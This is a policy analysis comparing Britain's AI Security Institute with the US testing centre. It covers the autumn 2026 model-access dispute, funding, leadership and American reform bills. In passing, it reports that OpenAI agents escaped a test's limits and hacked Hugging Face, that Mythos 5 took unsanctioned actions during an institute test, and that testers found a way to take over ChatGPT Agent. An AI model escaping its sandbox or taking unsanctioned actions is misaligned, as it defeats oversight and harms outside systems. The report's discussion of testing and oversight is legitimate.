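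On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The newspaper attributed the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

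*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's, so the actual interruption may have been longer. Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute on 1 September, 23 days before the first story and 40 days before the second. According to Jones, it was the first time the company had released a model without the institute's testing.

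The reason for Anthropic's decision is less clear than Butcher's article implies. Butcher wrote that a White House order led Anthropic to restrict the model, which may be right if the order was several weeks old when Politico learned of it. Anthropic said at the launch that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the government to extend access to international partners. This suggests that the government was involved from the start, but it does not prove that officials specifically told the company to exclude the institute.

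US officials also seem to have applied the rule unevenly. The senior official said an American review was the policy for "every new frontier model", yet the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. They may have finished reviewing Astra first, or they may have tightened the policy later in the month.

### What the UK institute lost

The institute had no early access to Mythos 5.1, a model it had particularly good reason to test. Anthropic's system card described Mythos 5.1 and its public twin, Fable 5.1, as having the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released. The previous version, Mythos 5, had taken most of the unsanctioned actions in the institute's July incident. The institute had the staff and simulations to check whether the new version would also take such actions, and on 28 September it published the same test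 for GPT-6 Astra.

The institute could still test Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, because Anthropic released it for general use. It could look for ways around the public safeguards like any other skilled customer. But it could not properly measure the model's underlying hacking ability, because the safeguards would block many of the tasks. It also could not tell Anthropic about a weakness before customers had the model.

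Other outside testers still had access. METR examined how much the new model could speed up AI research, according to Anthropic's system card. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that US organisations similar to the institute had received the model. The restriction therefore seems to have depended more on nationality than on doubts about outside testing.

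The timing of other launches adds to the uncertainty. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House request applied to new models from both companies. Once the models were public, the institute could use them as a customer, so it mainly lost the chance to test them early and with fewer safeguards.

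The effect on the institute's work is hard to measure because the institute had already paused its most dangerous hacking tests after the July incident. Most of them restarted in the week of 1 October, so the pause covered about the first week of the 17 days. Low activity in September might be due to the lack of models, the pause or both. Even with full access, the institute would probably have had to postpone some tests of Mythos 5.1.

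The institute still had its staff, Inspect, its private tasks and its computing, and nobody stopped it from publishing the critical Astra results during the dispute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it could use these resources for more work that doesn't depend on early access. They suggest helping to build a British industry of independent testers, setting requirements for government buyers, and researching ways to verify AI systems and trace what agents do. They also warn against spreading the technical staff across too many projects.

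These are sensible suggestions, but they would not replace what the institute lost. Extra engineers cannot test a closed model without access to it, and open-weight models were still months behind the best closed ones. The institute can still warn the public about a weakness after a model's release, but attackers may have found it by then.

Access seems to have returned in practice, at least from OpenAI. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which would have been difficult without the company's help. That test is stronger evidence for the Telegraph's story than the articles that repeated it. But the institute has no more legal right to the next model than it had in September, and it could lose access again if Washington makes another request.

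### Lost access and lost publication compared

The UK institute could not get access to an important model, though it was still free to write what it liked about models. The US centre apparently still had models to test but could no longer publish its findings. The UK institute's problem was more damaging while it lasted, because an evaluator can't recover the chance to test a model before release, while the US centre's private results may still have helped officials and developers fix problems.

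The publication halt has lasted much longer, however. By early December it had gone on for nearly six months, with only the two July reports as exceptions. Secrecy also makes a testing body harder to assess from outside. If the centre's work got worse because people left or officials ignored it, nobody outside government would see the scores that might reveal this.

These cases do not prove that a large technical staff protects a government's freedom to publish. No British minister is known to have ordered the UK institute to stop publishing its model reports. If one did, the institute would probably have to obey, because it is part of a government department and has no separate legal status. The institute did use the freedom it had, including to report an embarrassing failure of its own.

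In the September dispute, the White House wanted American agencies to see American models first. A centre of any size inside the US government would have benefited from that, so the dispute did not show that the US centre was better at securing access. Britain had more testers and more money, but most of the developers it depended on were in another country.

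## Explanations offered for the difference

Officials, legislators and analysts mostly agree that the UK institute can do more of its own testing than the US centre, but they disagree about why. Some credit Britain's hiring methods, while others point to money, support from prime ministers, or the drawbacks of putting a testing centre inside NIST. Some also cite AI developers' goodwill, though this does not easily explain the difference because both bodies depend on it.

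### Hiring and technical leadership

The people behind the British hiring scheme think it was essential. Jade Leung told the Civil Service Commission that the process "enabled us to compete successfully" for specialists sought by employers worldwide. Outside the institute, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credited it with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than companies pay, and called its technical staff "its most critical asset". MPs from three parties agreed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, which attributed the institute's work to "voluntary cooperation, and its access to talent".

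Technical leaders probably helped too, by attracting other specialists and getting results to ministers. Transformer noted that Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was chief technology officer. The interim director who started in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

The hiring scheme is unlikely to have been the original cause, because the institute approached the Commission in 2024 and by May of that year had already released Inspect and published its first test results. It must have recruited its first researchers in some other way, perhaps through individual exceptions. The scheme better explains how an already good team grew large. As for leadership, the US centre had Paul Christiano, one of the best-known scientists in the field, but it stayed small.

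### Money

IFP made the most detailed case that the US centre lacks money. It argued that the centre could not do what the administration had asked "with the budget of a small pilot project". Its main example was the reaction to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Mythos came out, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. IFP thinks a properly funded centre would have left officials better prepared.

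That may be right about the surprise. But more money for the centre would not have given another agency access to Anthropic's model.

IFP recommended a budget of $84 million for the centre, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, and listed several ways for the administration to find money without waiting for Congress. The Commerce Department could move funds within NIST or use its Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off investments. Other agencies could pay the centre to run evaluations for them. If officials had these options and left the budget at $15 million, the centre's low priority partly caused the shortage.

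Transformer doubted that even a budget as large as the UK institute's would give the centre the authority it needs. That is a fair point about the centre's influence, but it applies less to testing, because the UK institute has no authority over releases either and still does a great deal of testing.

Funding has continued to grow in Britain. The latest Budget provides £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The document does not give the institute's share, which may include the £120 million the Treasury promised in October.

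### Backing from the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the pace of AI development. The next day, Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Liam Byrne, a committee member who had asked him about AI, published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

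The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quoted further passages in which the directors saw "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems and warned that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might come only after it had started.

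Prime Minister Burnham read the institute's findings out in Parliament within a day, which few research teams can get a prime minister to do. He asked the institute to publish the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also credited Rishi Sunak, from the rival party, with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset". Support from both main parties helps the institute because it hires people on two-year terms and asks companies to trust it with unreleased models.

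The letter is good evidence of direct access to the top of government, but how much it changed Burnham's mind is less clear. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and he told MPs that his intervention also came from those conversations and from talks with other leaders. He also mentioned that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The letter arrived the day before a planned hearing and the government published it that same afternoon, so officials may well have prepared it for the hearing.

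The letter also came three years after the institute began. By then, the institute may have gained influence because it was strong, so the letter does not show that influence made it strong. The £100 million that Sunak's government gave the original taskforce is better evidence for that, because it came before the results.

High-level political attention has helped less in the United States, where White House officials removed the centre's director after four days and then stopped most of its model reports. The UK institute benefits from such attention only if prime ministers want to hear its findings and let it publish them.

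### Accountability to Parliament

Byrne, who chairs what was then called the Business and Trade Committee, had found the institute much harder to reach than Burnham did. The committee wanted the institute's evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne complained that the committee had asked in July for a meeting and received no confirmation for almost two months. The institute then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne asked for a new date and a reply by 15 September.

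The institute appeared before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke on the first of three panels, representatives of four AI companies on the second, and the institute and senior government officials on the third.

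The complaint was therefore about a delay rather than a lasting refusal. The institute also had an unusually difficult summer, as Burnham broke up its department in July and one of the institute's tests went badly wrong a few days later. One slow reply is weak evidence of a general problem. Still, MPs cannot properly scrutinise a body that chooses when to answer them, and the institute would probably not have kept the prime minister waiting two months.

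The AI Security Institute's legal position is a more lasting weakness. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports that ministers planned a bill to turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body, which is a public organisation that a department funds but does not run day to day. The bill would also have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. Britain still has no law on frontier AI, and the AI Security Institute has since moved closer to the prime minister. As an arm's-length body, it might have waited longer for his attention, but it would have been in a better position to publish something he disliked.

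### NIST's habits and the Commerce Department

Some American reformers think the centre doesn't belong in the Commerce Department. The department's main mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, which could conflict with finding dangers in the products of leading American companies. According to Transformer's sources, some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Energy Department already has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

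ControlAI, a campaign group that opposes anyone developing superintelligent AI, wanted a more radical change. Its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* called for an independent agency outside the Commerce Department with the power to regulate developers and enforce safety standards.

The argument about NIST's culture is mostly implicit in these proposals. An agency that writes voluntary guidance gets used to consulting widely and seeking agreement. Those habits suit measurement standards that will last for decades but are less useful to a team that has a few days to test an unreleased model and may have to publish something the developer dislikes.

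The centre's record doesn't fit this explanation very well. It completed more than 40 evaluations while it was part of NIST and found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. The Commerce Department didn't always put business first either. In June 2026, it restricted Anthropic's two best models. The White House officials who interfered most with the centre could have given the same orders to an office in the Energy Department.

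The UK institute also spent its first years in a department with an interest in promoting technology, under governments that wanted AI to raise growth. The best support for the Commerce explanation is probably the US centre's list of duties, which includes defending American companies against foreign regulation. This work must take up some staff time and may make the centre more reluctant to embarrass those companies.

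### Developers' goodwill

MPs plausibly attributed the UK institute's success partly to voluntary cooperation. OpenAI gave the institute inside information about its own safeguards, which a government cannot obtain by paying higher salaries. Developers also have more reason to give access to testers who find serious flaws, so a slightly more skilled institute could end up with much more access.

But the two bodies depend on many of the same companies, and the US centre has agreements with five of them. The UK institute also hired its early staff when it couldn't rely on companies' goodwill for access to models, so reliable access can't have been a condition for building the team. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported MPs' concern that some developers had not let the institute test models before release, despite what companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit.

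Reliance on companies' goodwill explains the limits that both bodies share better than it explains the difference between them. In *Guardrails for growth*, the committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, the second being the "lack of statutory powers for model access". It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give early access to models, disclose incidents, or act when the government disagrees with them about a model's safety.

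Ministers have been slow to settle the question. In an April 2026 answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan wrote that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". He described the institute's role as building evidence. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

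By 23 September, Narayan (2026) had told Byrne that he was considering "the full range of potential interventions". On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked for new models to be withheld from the UK institute. According to Byrne, senior officials admitted in October that the government had still not decided how or when to act. Burnham's announcement on 30 November still did not require companies to share models. He asked them to be transparent and offered the institute's help with evaluation.

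Close relations with developers can also create conflicts of interest. In her letter, Onwurah raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. Clifford does not run the institute, so this does not cast doubt on its tests. But a government that relies on developers' goodwill will tend to value people whom developers trust, and the developers may want to hire them too.

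### Causes that arrived together

Each of these explanations may be partly right, but the two institutes differed in at least four ways, and two cases are too few to show how much each explanation contributed. In 2023, the British government gave its testers generous funding and the prime minister's attention, and it held a summit at which developers promised to cooperate. The American institute started at almost the same time with less money, in an agency with different habits.

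Changes within one country are a little more informative. The US centre kept testing after it lost its director in April 2026, so its work did not depend on one leader, at least for a few weeks. But neither country has changed only its testers' budget. The US would come close if Congress approved the president's request to raise the centre's budget to about $27 million. If the centre then found many more flaws while remaining at NIST without legal powers, the case that funding explains the difference would be much stronger.

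Comparisons with other countries might also help separate the causes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted similar institutes in ten of them, including France and Japan, and these institutes presumably vary in funding, political support and closeness to developers.

Most of the people offering explanations have a stake in them. Leung and the Civil Service Commission were praising their own scheme, and IFP wants Congress to spend more. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose head of public policy inspired one of the ideas in its article. MPs who want new powers for the state have reason to emphasise the weakness of voluntary access. Their explanations may still be right, but developers' staff who have worked with both bodies would be better witnesses. They have said little in public about which was more useful or why.

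### What the American bills would change

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most modest of the American reform bills. It would give the US centre a basis in law, so that an administration could not easily abolish it, and authorise up to $20 million a year. It also calls for a study of whether the centre needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST, either to join another Commerce Department office or to become a separate agency within the department. The sponsors evidently think the centre is doing the right work but that its position is insecure.

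Some lawmakers wanted to authorise much more, but dropped the idea because a procedural rule prevents a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. An authorisation also only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money. At IFP's cost per post, $20 million would pay for about 44 people. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the centre could then do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

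The draft Great American AI Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is meant to address the centre's budget, its location and the shortage of outside scrutiny. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, slightly more than the UK institute's annual budget, and move it out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. The centre would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

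The draft failed because of a provision unrelated to testing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. Most Democrats objected, and Transformer thought this had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress. The sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately.

In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and its requirements would depend on the developer's size.

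By December, the debate had moved on to legal powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three proposals, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which is a large change since June.

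| Proposal | What it would change | Problem it mainly addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Legal basis, up to $20 million, study of leaving NIST | Insecure position and small budget | House Science Committee considered it in June; not known to have passed the House |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million, move out of NIST, licensed auditors | Budget, location and lack of outside audits | Draft; sponsors turned to separate bills |
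| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator with power to block models; the least prescriptive of the three | Lack of legal authority | Proposed, not law |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator; developers need approval before release | Lack of legal authority | Proposed in the Senate, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator; government evaluators inside AI companies | Lack of authority and inside access | Discussion draft |

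All three December proposals would keep the regulator in Commerce, so their sponsors evidently do not think the department's commercial mission disqualifies it. The proposals would also give the regulator more power than the UK institute has. The UK institute built its capacity without any power to block a model, so its history can't show whether such a power would help. A regulator could presumably obtain models that a voluntary tester cannot, but it would need staff who could test them. If Congress created the powers without paying for the staff, the regulator would have to rely on companies' own results or on outside auditors.

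None of the five proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Whether the United States could copy Britain

Bullock would like the United States to be able "to do stuff that UK AISI does", especially because most of the leading developers are American. Transformer cautioned that simply copying the British model might not be feasible or effective, partly because the two governments work differently.

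A British prime minister usually controls a majority in Parliament and can create an institute, fund it and move it to another department within months. In the United States, Congress controls funding, and two months into fiscal 2027 it still had not passed a full budget for that year. American expertise is also spread among more agencies. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department have their own specialists and their own claims to the work, so a single institute on the British model might duplicate their work or lose disputes with them over who should do it.

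These differences don't fully explain the centre's small size. Two administrations created, renamed and redirected it without a new law, and officials could also have used the other funding sources IFP identified without one. The American system makes it hard to establish a large, permanent centre, but a president could still have made the existing one a priority.

Bullock thinks little may change until "some scary thing happens", after which there could be sudden interest in strengthening the centre. The reaction to Mythos partly supports him, since many proposals followed within a few months. It also shows the risk of waiting for a scare, because the administration gave the new testing process to other agencies.

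### A convening role for the UK institute

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who wrote in a personal capacity, want the UK institute to depend less on early access to models. They argue that it can no longer take that access for granted and faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. Among other things, they propose that it help build up assurance firms, private companies that check AI systems for customers.

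The institute would maintain Inspect as a common tool for these firms and help set requirements for testing AI in sensitive places, such as critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which assesses organisations that test and certify products, could then certify firms that met the requirements. Certification would give government departments a list of reliable suppliers and help the firms win private customers.

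The industry already exists on a modest scale. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite government figures that it provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the British economy, and a projection that it could add nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 if the government takes the right steps. That would require very rapid growth, but the government's fund for new assurance technology is only £11 million.

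This would make the institute more like NIST. It would spend more time agreeing requirements with outside firms and improving their methods, and probably less time testing unreleased models itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that it would need a wider remit, which only ministers can give it. They also say it should avoid becoming a research funder, although it already funds more than 60 outside teams through the Alignment Project.

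The plan is stronger for AI systems already in use than for unreleased models. A hospital can let a certified firm test a system it has bought, but the firm cannot test OpenAI's next model without OpenAI's permission. The institute would also need to keep its own testers working on the best models, or it would soon struggle to judge the firms' methods.

Burnham has already started to widen the institute's role. He has offered its expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. He also wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, and told MPs that these experts could work inside the AI companies. That will also need the companies' consent unless Parliament changes the law.
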